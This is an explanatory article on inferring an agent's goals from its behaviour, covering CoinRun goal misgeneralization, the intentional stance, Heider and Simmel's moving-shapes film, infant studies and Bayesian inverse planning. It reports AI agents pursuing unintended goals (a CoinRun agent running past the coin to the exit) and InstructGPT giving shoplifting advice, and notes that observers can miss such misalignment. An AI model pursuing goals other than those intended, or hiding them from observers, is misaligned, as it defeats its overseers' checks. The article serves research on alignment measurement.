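# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, and using the inference to measure goal alignment

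## What is an agent's intended goal, and who intends it?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. A driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crosswalk infers that the person means to cross. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that this is much more efficient than calculating from the person's leg movements where they will be in a few seconds. In AI safety, an observer can also use goal inference to check whether a system is pursuing the purpose its builder intended. If the inferred goal doesn't match that purpose, something has gone wrong in either the system or the observer's inference.

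The video game CoinRun shows why it can be hard to say what an agent's intended goal is. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game as a test for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, which are fatal to touch, to reach a single coin at the far right. Training adjusts the agent to increase a number called the reward, which it earns only by collecting the coin. After enough training, the agent runs and jumps to the right-hand end and takes the coin.

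When an agent is trained on levels where the coin is always at the end, its runs fit the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such an agent and then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

### Three goals under one word

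"The agent's goal" can mean three things in this story. The *intended goal* is what the designer or user wants the agent to pursue, here the coin. The *pursued goal* is the one that explains the agent's choices, if any does. The levels where the coin was moved suggest that this was the exit or something close to it. The *attributed goal* is the one an observer ascribes to the agent, and two people watching the same run can attribute different goals.

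Misalignment is a gap between the intended goal and the pursued goal. Misreading is a gap between the pursued goal and the attributed goal. The two gaps can occur separately or together:

| Intended | Pursued | Attributed | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | coin | coin | aligned, and the observer sees it |
| coin | exit | exit | misaligned, and the observer sees it |
| coin | coin | exit | aligned, but the observer raises a false alarm |
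| coin | exit | coin | misaligned, and the observer misses it |

An observer never sees the pursued goal directly and can only compare the attributed goal with the intended one. These match if the agent pursues the coin, but also if it pursues the exit and the observer mistakenly thinks it wants the coin. Someone who had watched only the training levels could easily make this mistake and would have no way of finding out. Measuring alignment by goal inference therefore requires knowing how good the observers are at inferring goals, as well as what they answered.

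The terms in the literature only partly overlap with these. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective from the behavioral objective, which the agent appears to optimize. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (the scoring function they actually train with) and the revealed objective (whatever best describes the resulting behaviour). Neither set of terms specifies who is observing the agent. This matters little when the researchers placed the coin themselves, but it matters more when the judges are people with partial evidence. In an experiment in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (2018), participants watched an actor frame by frame and assigned a probability to its intention at each frame. They already leaned towards "it wants an apple" when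 the actor had only just appeared in front of one. An attributed goal is often a set of probabilities like this, which changes as the observer sees more and can form before the actor has done much to support it.

### Whose intention?

"What the designer wants" sounds like one thing, and it often isn't. The wish can differ from the scoring function, which is the designer's attempt to write the wish down. The intended goal, as the term works here, is the wish. (The "intended objective" of Langosco and colleagues is the training reward, which in CoinRun comes to the same thing.)

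The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, may have wanted something different from what they told its human raters to prefer. OpenAI tuned the model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative regardless of harm. But they also report that the raters were told during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. If the raters would have preferred the harmful answer, then the model did what its training rewarded, and the developers' instructions to the raters didn't match what the developers wanted. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

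A wish can also be too vague to determine the intended goal. "Collect the coin at the end of the level" leaves open whether the coin or the end matters, and nobody needs to choose until the coin is moved. In CoinRun, the reward is at least tied to the coin. Langosco and colleagues also describe a maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line and later, when offered a yellow gem and a red line, usually went for the gem. Whether that agent is misaligned depends on whether its designers meant lines or yellow things, and the reward used in training was the same for both.

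Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system's goals fit those of its operator, from social alignment, where they fit the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, an operator builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, political polarization rises sharply, and the operator keeps using it. Relative to the operator's goal, the model has not failed. Observing the model could establish that it pursues engagement, but not whether engagement was a good goal to give it. Calling a system aligned is therefore incomplete without specifying whose goals it is aligned with.

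"Intended" has a second sense, which concerns the agent's own aims. A person who reaches for the salt and knocks over a glass has caused a spill without intending it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives the philosophers' usage: an intentional action is one that an agent does for a reason, and it is directed to a goal. The contrast is between what an agent aims at and what it merely causes. Coins make the point nicely, because an agent that ignores them still bumps into some. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, the standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, so reaching the coin is weak evidence of aiming at it. (Telling aims from side effects takes tests of its own.)

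From here on, "intended goal" means the designer's or user's goal, and "pursued goal" means what the agent itself aims at. Saying that an agent "intends" something means that it aims at it, rather than merely bringing it about.

### The vocabulary, and Bayes' rule

An *agent* is anything that acts on its surroundings and can usefully be described as pursuing goals. This definition comes from Korinek and Balwit, who accept that it has no sharp boundary. The same robot may count as an agent while it is running and as a piece of metal when it is being taken to the scrapyard. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin. An *action* is one of the moves available to the agent. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that an observer sees. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action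 in each state.

A *reward function* expresses a goal mathematically by assigning a number to states or actions. In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, the function gives 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Researchers can use a reward function to train an agent or to state a hypothesis about the agent's goal, and these two uses are easy to confuse. The hypothesis can be any reward function, including one not used in training. For example, a function that gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end and 0 otherwise describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than the reward used to train it.

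The observer starts with some candidate goals and a probability for each, the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a trajectory under a goal is the probability that an agent with that goal would have produced it. The *posterior* is the observer's probability for each goal after seeing the trajectory. Bayes' rule connects them. For a goal $g$ and a trajectory $\tau$,

$$P(g \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(\tau \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

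The numerator multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The denominator adds up the same product over all candidates so that the posterior probabilities sum to one.

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the agent's goal is the coin and 0.2 that it is the exit (these numbers are invented). In training levels, both goals lead to the same run, so the likelihoods are equal and the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however many levels the observer watches. Then the agent passes by the coin in a level where the coin has been moved. If a coin-seeker would do this 5% of the time, through clumsiness, and an exit-seeker 90% of the time, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the coin and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the exit. The probability that the goal is the coin falls to 0.04/0.22, or about 18%. After a second such level, it falls to about 1%, if the two runs are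 independent given the goal.

The rule only divides belief among the goals the observer has listed. An observer who never thought of the exit has in effect given it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Langosco and colleagues state the same rule for reward functions and concede that a useful prior over them is generally hard to define. The example also shows a limit on inferring goals from actions. One can work out actions from a goal well enough, at least in theory, but one cannot work back to the goal when two goals call for the same actions, as the coin and the exit did throughout training. This counts against Korinek and Balwit's description of goals and actions as two views of the same thing, between which one can translate freely in either direction.

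### The intentional stance

The usual defence of asking what a neural network "wants" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical makeup, roughly as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, and so predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the set time, whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its position and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. People play against chess computers this way. They can predict that the machine won't take a knight if doing so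 would lose a rook, without having read any of its program.

Dennett saw that the strategy could work on everything. He suggests that we could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern is ruled out because this explanation doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't predict before. By the same standard, saying that the CoinRun agent is heading for the exit is useful because it lets us predict what the agent will do in levels where the coin is somewhere new.

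None of this requires the system to have experiences. Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional stance*, counts any system that the strategy predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". His wording shifted on whether such a system *really* has beliefs and desires. A definition of his in *Intentional systems* (2023) "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict. *True Believers* makes the stronger claim that a system the strategy reliably predicts is a believer "in the fullest sense". Goal inference needs only the weaker claim. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of a goal requires neither an inner representation of it nor a desire to pursue it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly prefers the word "goal"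 because people do not usually take it to imply a mind. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of a room at 70 degrees.

Taking the intentional stance means ascribing beliefs to an agent as well as desires. An agent that runs past a coin may not care about coins, or it may care about them but fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place, a possibility that Langosco and colleagues mention. Attributing any goal to an agent therefore requires some assumption about what it can perceive and what it knows.

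Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse heading for cheese in a maze might want that particular piece or any cheese, and it might want to eat now, secure the cheese for later, or just stop being hungry. They see no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it, and they conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett would partly agree. He allows that two rival interpretations of the same creature may be about equally good, but insists that how well each one predicts is an objective fact. That may be enough for checking alignment, because the observer only needs a description fine enough to separate the intended goal from the alternatives that would cause trouble. Whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the exit can be a good question even if "exit"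 remains a little vague. But a system may also pursue nothing worth calling a goal, which is why the definition above includes "if there is one".

### Who is reading whom

A machine can infer a person's goals from behaviour, or a person can infer a machine's. Much technical work addresses the first case. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) present an algorithm that learns one policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which may be clumsy or biased, and then scores an unfinished trajectory against each policy. They offer it as a step towards aligning AI systems with human intentions. Bayes' rule applies in the same way in both cases, but the purpose differs. A machine observes a person to infer the intended goal, whereas a person observing a machine usually knows the intended goal already and wants to find out whether the machine pursues it.

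Someone who interprets a machine from the outside is doing what Chalmers calls behavioural interpretability, which studies what a system does with its inputs. He distinguishes this from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the system's internal workings, and finds the same division in the philosophy of the 1970s. David Lewis asked how to get from all the physical facts about a person to their beliefs and desires, whereas Donald Davidson allowed his interpreter only the person's behaviour. Someone watching the CoinRun agent, like Davidson's interpreter, has only its behaviour, though whoever runs the game can also move the coin.

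## Why do people see goals in moving shapes?

People readily attribute goals to things that have no face, body or wants. Heider and Simmel (1944) demonstrated this in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* with a film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a door. They made the film by laying cardboard cutouts on a lit glass plate and photographing them after each small push.

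The large triangle goes into the rectangle, or "house", and the small triangle and the disc arrive outside. The large triangle comes out and fights the small one while the disc goes inside. Then the large triangle goes back in and chases the disc around until the small triangle opens the door and the disc gets out. The large triangle comes out, chases the pair twice around the house, loses them and breaks down the walls. Heider and Simmel describe the film in much the same words, because they found a purely geometrical description too complicated to follow.

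They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. They told the first group, of 34, only to write down what happened. They told the second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as actions of persons and gave them ten questions, such as what kind of person the big triangle was and why the disc went into the house. The third group, of 44, had the same instruction as the second but saw the film backwards and answered four of the questions.

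Of the 34 women who could describe the film however they liked, 33 described the actions of living things, mostly people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. The one who didn't describe living things wrote about rectangles and circular motion, but near the end she too called the large triangle "he". This is the study's best evidence that people attribute goals spontaneously, because the other women were told to see the shapes as people. Some of the questions they were asked also presupposed an answer. For example, "Why did the two triangles fight?" presupposes that the triangles fought rather than merely collided.

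The questions were more useful for finding out where a particular goal comes from. Of the 36 women who answered all ten, 33 said the disc entered the house for protection. Yet when the large triangle entered the house, viewers took it to be in pursuit, though both figures only crossed a doorway. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers cannot infer a motive from a movement alone and must use the events around it. Responses to the film played backwards support this. In the chase around the house, the small triangle and the disc now moved behind the large triangle. Four viewers said the pair were chasing the large triangle, which they had generally taken for a coward or a wrongdoer. Five said it was leading the pair, including one who saw a landlord showing tenants a house.

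Heider and Simmel did not try to establish whether any of these answers was correct. Viewers attribute goals to the shapes in the film, but the shapes pursue no goals that could be compared with the attributed ones.

### Reaches, jumps and detours

Later researchers used simpler displays to find out which features of motion suggest a goal. Many of them tested infants, who have had little time to learn how people behave. Researchers usually show an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant looks at it for less time, then change something and measure how long the infant looks. Longer looking suggests that the infant did not expect the change.

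*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) reviews a 1998 experiment by Woodward in which infants of 6 and 9 months watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects. Woodward then swapped the objects' positions, and the hand moved either along a new path to the same object or along the old path to the other object. Infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other object, even though its path was familiar. They had apparently connected the reach with the object rather than the path.

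That does not show that infants understand the reach as a means of getting the object, as Csibra (2003) points out in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*. They may only have noticed which object the hand ended up holding. A better test is whether they expect the movement to change when it stops being useful. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, ran such a test with an animation in which one ball jumped over an obstacle to reach another. They then removed the obstacle, and the ball either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. If they had only been reacting to novelty, they would have looked longer at the straight path. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the moving ball from the start, so the jump never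 helped it reach the other ball. These infants did not show the same surprise at the jump. Csibra reports this pattern at both 9 and 12 months.

Reaching the same end by different routes is a related cue. Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a big ball following a small one. The small ball passed through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the big ball went around them to keep following it. When the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour than if it went through. Another version showed the end of the chase, which had previously been out of view. The small ball stopped, and infants looked longer if the big ball went past than if it stopped beside the small one. They had never seen the big ball catch the small one, but they seemed to expect it to try.

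Csibra explains these results with three elements: what the agent does, the end state it reaches, and the physical constraints on getting there. An observer who assumes that the action is an efficient way to reach the end state under those constraints can infer any one of the three from the other two. Even the constraints can be inferred this way. When a screen hid the space under a jumping ball, 12-month-olds looked longer if removing the screen revealed empty space than if it revealed an obstacle.

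Csibra calls this way of interpreting events the *teleological stance*. It resembles Dennett's intentional stance but does not involve attributing beliefs or desires to the agent. A baby can expect the ball to go straight without supposing that the ball thinks the way is clear. We cannot tell from the looking times which stance a baby takes, because both predict the same path when the agent's beliefs match its surroundings.

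The origin of this tendency is less clear. People might learn what purposeful human movement looks like and then project it onto shapes, or, as Csibra argues, certain patterns of motion might suggest goals without much experience of people. Experience does seem to help. In one study in Robson and Kuhlmeier's review, 3-month-olds, who can barely grasp, were given Velcro mittens that let them pick up Velcro objects. Afterwards they expected another person's hand to keep reaching for the same object, while infants without this practice did not. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because infants also attribute goals to non-human agents and to physically impossible actions, which they can't have practised. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, likewise conclude that infants can attribute goals without practice.

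### Moving by itself, and moving after something

When a triangle opens the door in Heider and Simmel's film, the two shapes move together, and nothing in that moment shows which is moving the other. Yet every viewer saw the triangle move the door, even when the film was played backwards. Heider and Simmel's explanation is that the door moves only when a figure is touching it, whereas the figures move by themselves all the time.

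In 1990 the psychologist David Premack proposed that infants treat anything that seems to move itself as acting intentionally. *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (Luo and Baillargeon, 2005) found that 5-month-olds attribute a goal to a box that appears to propel itself. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds attribute goals more readily to shapes that start moving by themselves than to shapes that another object launches. But self-started motion isn't necessary. When Csibra and his colleagues removed every sign of it from their animations, infants still attributed a goal as long as they could judge whether the movement was efficient. In *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, Huang, He and Chiang (2025) showed 48 infants a circle jumping over an obstacle on its way to a toy. The infants inferred a goal whether the circle started moving by itself or something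 else launched it.

Another cue is turning towards an object. In *Good intentions*, Nguyen and van Buren (2025) showed a moving dart that kept turning to face a disc, which gives a strong impression of intention. They compared it with displays in which the shape moved identically but faced away from the disc or 30 degrees to one side of it. They also showed darts that wandered at random, facing the way they were going. These looked alive but aimless, so looking alive and looking goal-directed are different impressions.

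Gao, Newman and Scholl studied how accurately a chaser has to aim for people to see a chase. They let its heading stray from the direct line to its target by up to a set angle, which they called *chasing subtlety*. Viewers became worse at spotting the chase as the angle grew. But pursuit can become hard to see well before it stops working. By simple geometry, a chaser that picks headings at random within 60 degrees on either side of a distant, stationary target still approaches at about 83% of its full speed on average.

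Other primates are sensitive to some of the same patterns. Atsumi, Koda and Masataka (2017), in *Goal attribution to inanimate moving objects by Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, trained macaques to respond to clips of one dot chasing another and not to clips of random motion. The monkeys might have learned to look for similar paths or for dots that stay close together, so the researchers tested both possibilities. Two monkeys responded above chance when the similarity of the paths was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only at chance when the paths matched perfectly, and eight humans did the same. Three monkeys also responded more to chases than to clips in which the dots stayed equally close but moved haphazardly.

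These results rule out two simple explanations, but they don't establish that a macaque thinks one dot wants to catch the other. Atsumi and colleagues acknowledge that they had very few animals and trained them for a long time (one needed 61 sessions). They also cite earlier work in which chimpanzees without such training looked longer when a shape kept jumping after its barrier had gone, much as human infants do.

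### Expecting efficiency changes what people report seeing

The expectation that others will act efficiently affects adults even when nobody asks them about goals. In an experiment reported in *Perceptual teleology* (Hudson, McDonough and colleagues, 2018), 85 people watched videos of a hand reaching for an object such as an apple or a stapler. The hand vanished partway, and participants then touched the spot on the screen where they had last seen the tip of its index finger.

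Some reaches were straight, and others arched over an obstacle. The researchers edited copies of the videos so that some arched reaches passed over empty space and some straight reaches headed into an obstacle. The hand moved identically in the original and the edited copy, so any difference between the touches had to come from the obstacle.

People touched too low in every condition. For arched reaches, they touched 8.7 pixels lower when there was no obstacle below the reach than when there was one. For straight reaches, they touched 5.7 pixels higher when an obstacle was in the way. Both shifts are small on a screen 1,050 pixels high, and both are towards the path an efficient actor would have taken.

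The effect appeared in participants whose only task was to report the position. It was larger in those who first had to say whether there was an obstacle, and larger again, though only marginally, in those who had to predict whether a rational actor would reach straight or go over. When the researchers replaced the hand with a motionless shape, the obstacle had no effect. In pilot testing, no participant guessed that the experiment was about efficiency.

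People thus seem to form this expectation without being told to, and probably without noticing, although attention strengthens it. Hudson and colleagues conclude that the teleological stance is at least partly perceptual. But their participants knew from the start which object the hand was reaching for, so the experiment is better evidence that people automatically expect an efficient path to a known goal than that they automatically infer an unknown goal.

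### When the movement is the goal

A dancer's steps are deliberate, but they aren't an efficient way of getting anywhere. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) suggest that observers who see such movement take the movement itself to be the goal. They call this a *movement-based goal*, as opposed to an *external goal* such as reaching a place or getting an object. They also point out that classic infant experiments didn't account for movement-based goals. A baby who thought a ball just wanted to jump would expect it to keep jumping, and the researchers would count this as a failure to see any goal.

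Schachner and Carey showed 128 adults a cartoon character called Tim, who jumped, moved left and came back, then jumped, moved right and came back, and then went left again. For 102 participants, Tim did this in empty space. The other 26 saw the same movements with coloured balls above him and a coloured box on each side, so he seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. Participants described Tim's intention in their own words and then saw one more move. The researchers had designed the sequence so that Tim should next go right if his goal was to follow the left-right pattern, but left if his goal was to sort the balls, because the last ball belonged in the left box.

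Across three experiments, people attributed movement-based goals only when the action looked intentional and was not an efficient means to an external goal. Schachner and Carey had predicted this from Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis that allows fewer outcomes gains more support when one of them occurs. In their example, a computer prints either random even numbers or random powers of two, and it prints 16 and 64. Both rules allow this output. But if the numbers go up to 100, there are 50 even numbers and only seven powers of two, so the output is about 50 times as likely under the powers-of-two rule.

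Any sequence of movements could be someone's goal, so the general hypothesis that an agent has a movement-based goal fits any behaviour. A specific movement-based goal, such as "slide right, slide left, jump and repeat", makes a precise prediction, but it is one of a vast number of possible sequences, so its prior probability is tiny. An external goal that fits the movements will therefore usually be more probable.

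### Goals that aren't there, and goals that make too much sense

Heider and Simmel's viewers largely agreed about the goals of pieces of cardboard, which have no goals, so agreement between observers doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two people had arranged the cardboard scene by scene to tell a story, though, and the viewers recovered much of the plot. The 44 women who watched the film backwards saw a version that nobody had composed as a story. All but two still described human actions, as the instructions required, but their stories had little in common. One described a prisoner and his executioner, and another described a husband and wife quarrelling over a child.

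The cues can also occur without a goal. Water running downhill goes around a stone, takes another route if someone moves the stone, and still reaches the bottom. Adults don't see a goal in this because they know how water behaves. They may not know how an unfamiliar machine works, and a trained agent that moves by itself and avoids obstacles will show most of the cues whether or not a goal explains its choices. People also seem to enjoy seeing goals. In ten experiments, Nguyen and van Buren found that observers consistently preferred goal-directed displays to matched controls, and ten more experiments with an implicit measure gave the same result. Nguyen and van Buren attribute the preference to goal-directed motion being easier to predict, but they did not test whether it leads people to see goals that aren't there.

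When an agent has a goal, observers may attribute a different one that makes more sense to them. If Tim were a program that only alternated left and right, people who saw the balls and boxes would think he was sorting. They would discover their mistake only when the pattern and the colours required different moves, just as the observer in CoinRun needs a level where the coin is somewhere else. Even an odd movement may not correct the mistake. The 12-month-olds who saw a ball jump behind a screen inferred an obstacle they had never seen. An adult who watches an agent take a pointless detour can likewise suppose that it is avoiding something, and so explain away evidence against the goal they attributed to it.

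## How can a goal be worked out from a path?

Infants who look longer at a pointless jump seem to expect agents to reach their goals efficiently. An observer can use the same expectation to calculate which goal would make an agent's actions a sensible plan. This is called *inverse planning*, because ordinary planning works out the actions from the goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares it to vision, in which a viewer has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of computer graphics. The backward direction is harder in both cases, because many scenes could produce the same image and many goals could produce the same path.

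The observer lists the candidate goals and works out how good each available action would be for each goal. The observer then uses a rule to turn these values into action probabilities, multiplies the probabilities along the path to get the path's likelihood under each goal, and applies Bayes' rule to turn the likelihoods into a posterior. The earlier CoinRun example assumed how often a coin-seeker and an exit-seeker would pass by the coin, whereas inverse planning derives such numbers from an account of how agents choose.

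### From a goal to action probabilities

If an agent receives a negative reward for every step until it reaches its goal, the value of an action is the total reward from taking it and then following the shortest path to the goal. $Q_g(s,a)$ denotes the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for an agent with goal $g$. A perfect planner would always take an action with the highest value. But an observer who assumed perfect planning would have to permanently rule out a goal after a single wasted step, and real agents often waste steps.

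The usual solution is the *softmax* rule, which makes better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

As in Bayes' rule, the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. The number $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. At $\beta = 0$, the agent ignores its goal and picks at random. When $\beta$ is large, it almost always picks a best action. The probabilities depend only on differences in value between actions. At $\beta = 1$, an action whose value is one unit lower than another's is less likely by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

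### The coin and the exit on a grid

For example, an agent on an open grid with no edges can move north, south, east or west at a cost of 1 per step. It starts at (0,0). A coin is at (4,4) and an exit is at (4,0), due east of the start. The observer sets $\beta = 1$, gives each goal a prior of 0.5, and sees the agent go east, east, north, north.

At the start, the coin is eight steps away. Going east or north leaves seven steps, so each of these moves has a value of −8, counting the move itself. Going west or south leaves nine steps, for a value of −10. The probability that a coin-seeker goes east is therefore

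$$P(\text{east} \mid \text{coin}) = \frac{e^{-8}}{2e^{-8} + 2e^{-10}} = \frac{1}{2 + 2e^{-2}} \approx 0.440$$

The exit is four steps away, and only east brings the agent closer. East has a value of −4 and the other three moves have a value of −6, so

$$P(\text{east} \mid \text{exit}) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4} + 3e^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-2}} \approx 0.711$$

Because the priors are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability of "coin" after one step is 0.440/(0.440 + 0.711), or 0.38. Repeating this for each step gives the rest of the table:

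| Step | Probability of step if coin | Probability of step if exit | Product so far, coin | Product so far, exit | Posterior for coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| east | 0.440 | 0.711 | 0.440 | 0.711 | 0.38 |
| east | 0.440 | 0.711 | 0.194 | 0.506 | 0.28 |
| north | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.0854 | 0.0487 | 0.64 |
| north | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.0376 | 0.0029 | 0.93 |

The probability of "coin" falls at first, even though both steps east lie on a shortest path to the coin. This is because a coin-seeker could just as well have gone north, whereas an exit-seeker had only one good move. The coin hypothesis spreads its probability over more actions, so it gets less support when one of them occurs, as "even numbers" did in Schachner and Carey's example.

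The first step north is still an ordinary move for a coin-seeker, but it leads away from the exit, so an exit-seeker would make it only about 10% of the time. An exit-seeker is even less likely to take the second step north, because at (2,1) both east and south lead towards the exit, which leaves less probability for the other two moves.

How quickly the observer becomes convinced depends heavily on $\beta$, which reflects how competent the observer takes the agent to be. At $\beta = 3$, the first step north would be enough to raise the probability of "coin" to 0.98, because an agent that rarely errs would hardly ever make that move on its way to the exit. At $\beta = 0.1$, all four steps would raise it only to 0.56.

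The observer can also use the posterior to predict the agent's next action. The observer works out how likely each action is under each goal, then averages these probabilities using the posterior as weights. At (2,2), the agent should go north again with probability 0.41 and south with probability 0.09. The same averaging works in a new layout if the observer assumes that the goal stays the same.

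### Do people judge as the calculation does?

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a small circle, introduced as an intelligent alien, moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Capital letters marked three possible destinations, and a wall partly blocked the way. Each animation paused before the alien reached a destination, and viewers rated how likely each one was. The calculation was like the one above, except that the alien had nine possible moves, including diagonal steps and staying put.

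The goal people infer from a path depends on the routes the agent could have taken but didn't. When the wall was solid, an alien going around it could have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, people rated B less likely after the same detour, because an alien heading for B would have gone straight through the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of inverse planning. They motivate these with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. If she had one fixed goal, an observer has to explain her turn as noise. If goals can change, she may have changed her mind. If goals can be compound, she may have been going to post a letter first and then hurry somewhere else. The researchers built a model for each possibility, and added a simple heuristic in which the goal is whatever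 the agent last moved towards.

They tested the models on three tasks, with a new group of people for each. In the second task, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete paths and judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

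| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Compound goal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal during the path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier moment afterwards | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because a heuristic with no memory scored 0.96. All the models gave similar answers on most trials. The difference came from trials in which the alien had gone around a wall that had a gap, and its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the detour, while the heuristic rated the two about the same. The evidence that people weigh the whole path comes from these few trials.

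The results of the third task favoured the compound-goal model. An alien's path sometimes bent through a particular square on the way to its destination. If a wall explained the bend, people expected the alien to go directly to its destination from a new starting point. If nothing explained the bend, they expected it to pass through that square again, and more strongly when the detour was longer or when they had seen it from several starting points. The model reproduced these expectations. A compound goal with enough subgoals can fit any path, so the model gives compound goals a lower prior probability and favours them only when a simple goal would require attributing too much of the path to chance.

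The best-matching model needed a $\beta$ of 2 in the first task, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assumed a noisier alien in the second task because the instructions said scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go, or because judging in retrospect is harder.

All these figures measure whether a model agrees with people, not whether either is right. The researchers drew each path with a destination in mind, but they compared the models with people's ratings, not the destination. They also told people that the alien was intelligent and, in the first two tasks, which destinations to consider.

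### Two agents, with bodies and forces

To find out how often people are right, researchers need displays in which the shapes have goals. For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's 1944 film. Two trapezoids move around a space with walls, discs they may be able to push, and a coloured landmark in each corner. The trapezoids differ in size and strength and can see only part of the scene. Each has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue disc to the red landmark or keeping the other trapezoid away from it. A planning program chooses each trapezoid's moves to achieve its goal, so these shapes have goals in a modest sense, unlike the cardboard triangles in the film.

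The researchers recruited 200 people to judge 100 test videos, with 20 people rating each one. On average, people picked the right goal from 36 options 78% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance. They identified the relation between the agents (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a separate experiment with other viewers, Ying and colleagues scored only the most common answer for each video, which was the right goal 97% of the time. The videos in the two experiments may not have been equally hard, but the higher score suggests that many individual errors were spread across different wrong answers, and that taking the most common answer removes them.

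Their model, SIMPLE, applies inverse planning to whole scenes. A hypothesis in SIMPLE specifies both agents' goals, their relation and their strengths. The model simulates what would happen if the hypothesis were true, using a planner to choose the agents' actions and a physics engine to work out the collisions and pushes. It then compares the simulated motion with the video:

$$P(\text{video} \mid \text{hypothesis}) = e^{-\beta \sum_t \lVert s^t - \hat{s}^t \rVert}$$

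Here $s^t$ is the observed state at time $t$ and $\hat{s}^t$ is the simulated one. The further the simulation strays from the video, the less likely the hypothesis. There are too many hypotheses to try them all, so SIMPLE starts with 15 based on quick cues from the motion, such as a disc getting closer to a landmark. Over six rounds, it looks for stretches where a simulation doesn't match the video, uses them to propose revised hypotheses, and keeps or rejects each one according to how well it fits the whole video. To get the probability of one agent's goal, it adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include that goal.

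SIMPLE was the most accurate of the models, and its goal accuracy did not differ significantly from people's in three of the four kinds of scene. In the fourth kind, both agents wanted the same disc in different places, and SIMPLE got 59% of the goals right while people got 76%. It often inferred that an agent was trying to thwart the other when the agent actually wanted the disc for itself. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while every other model's correlations were below 0.6.

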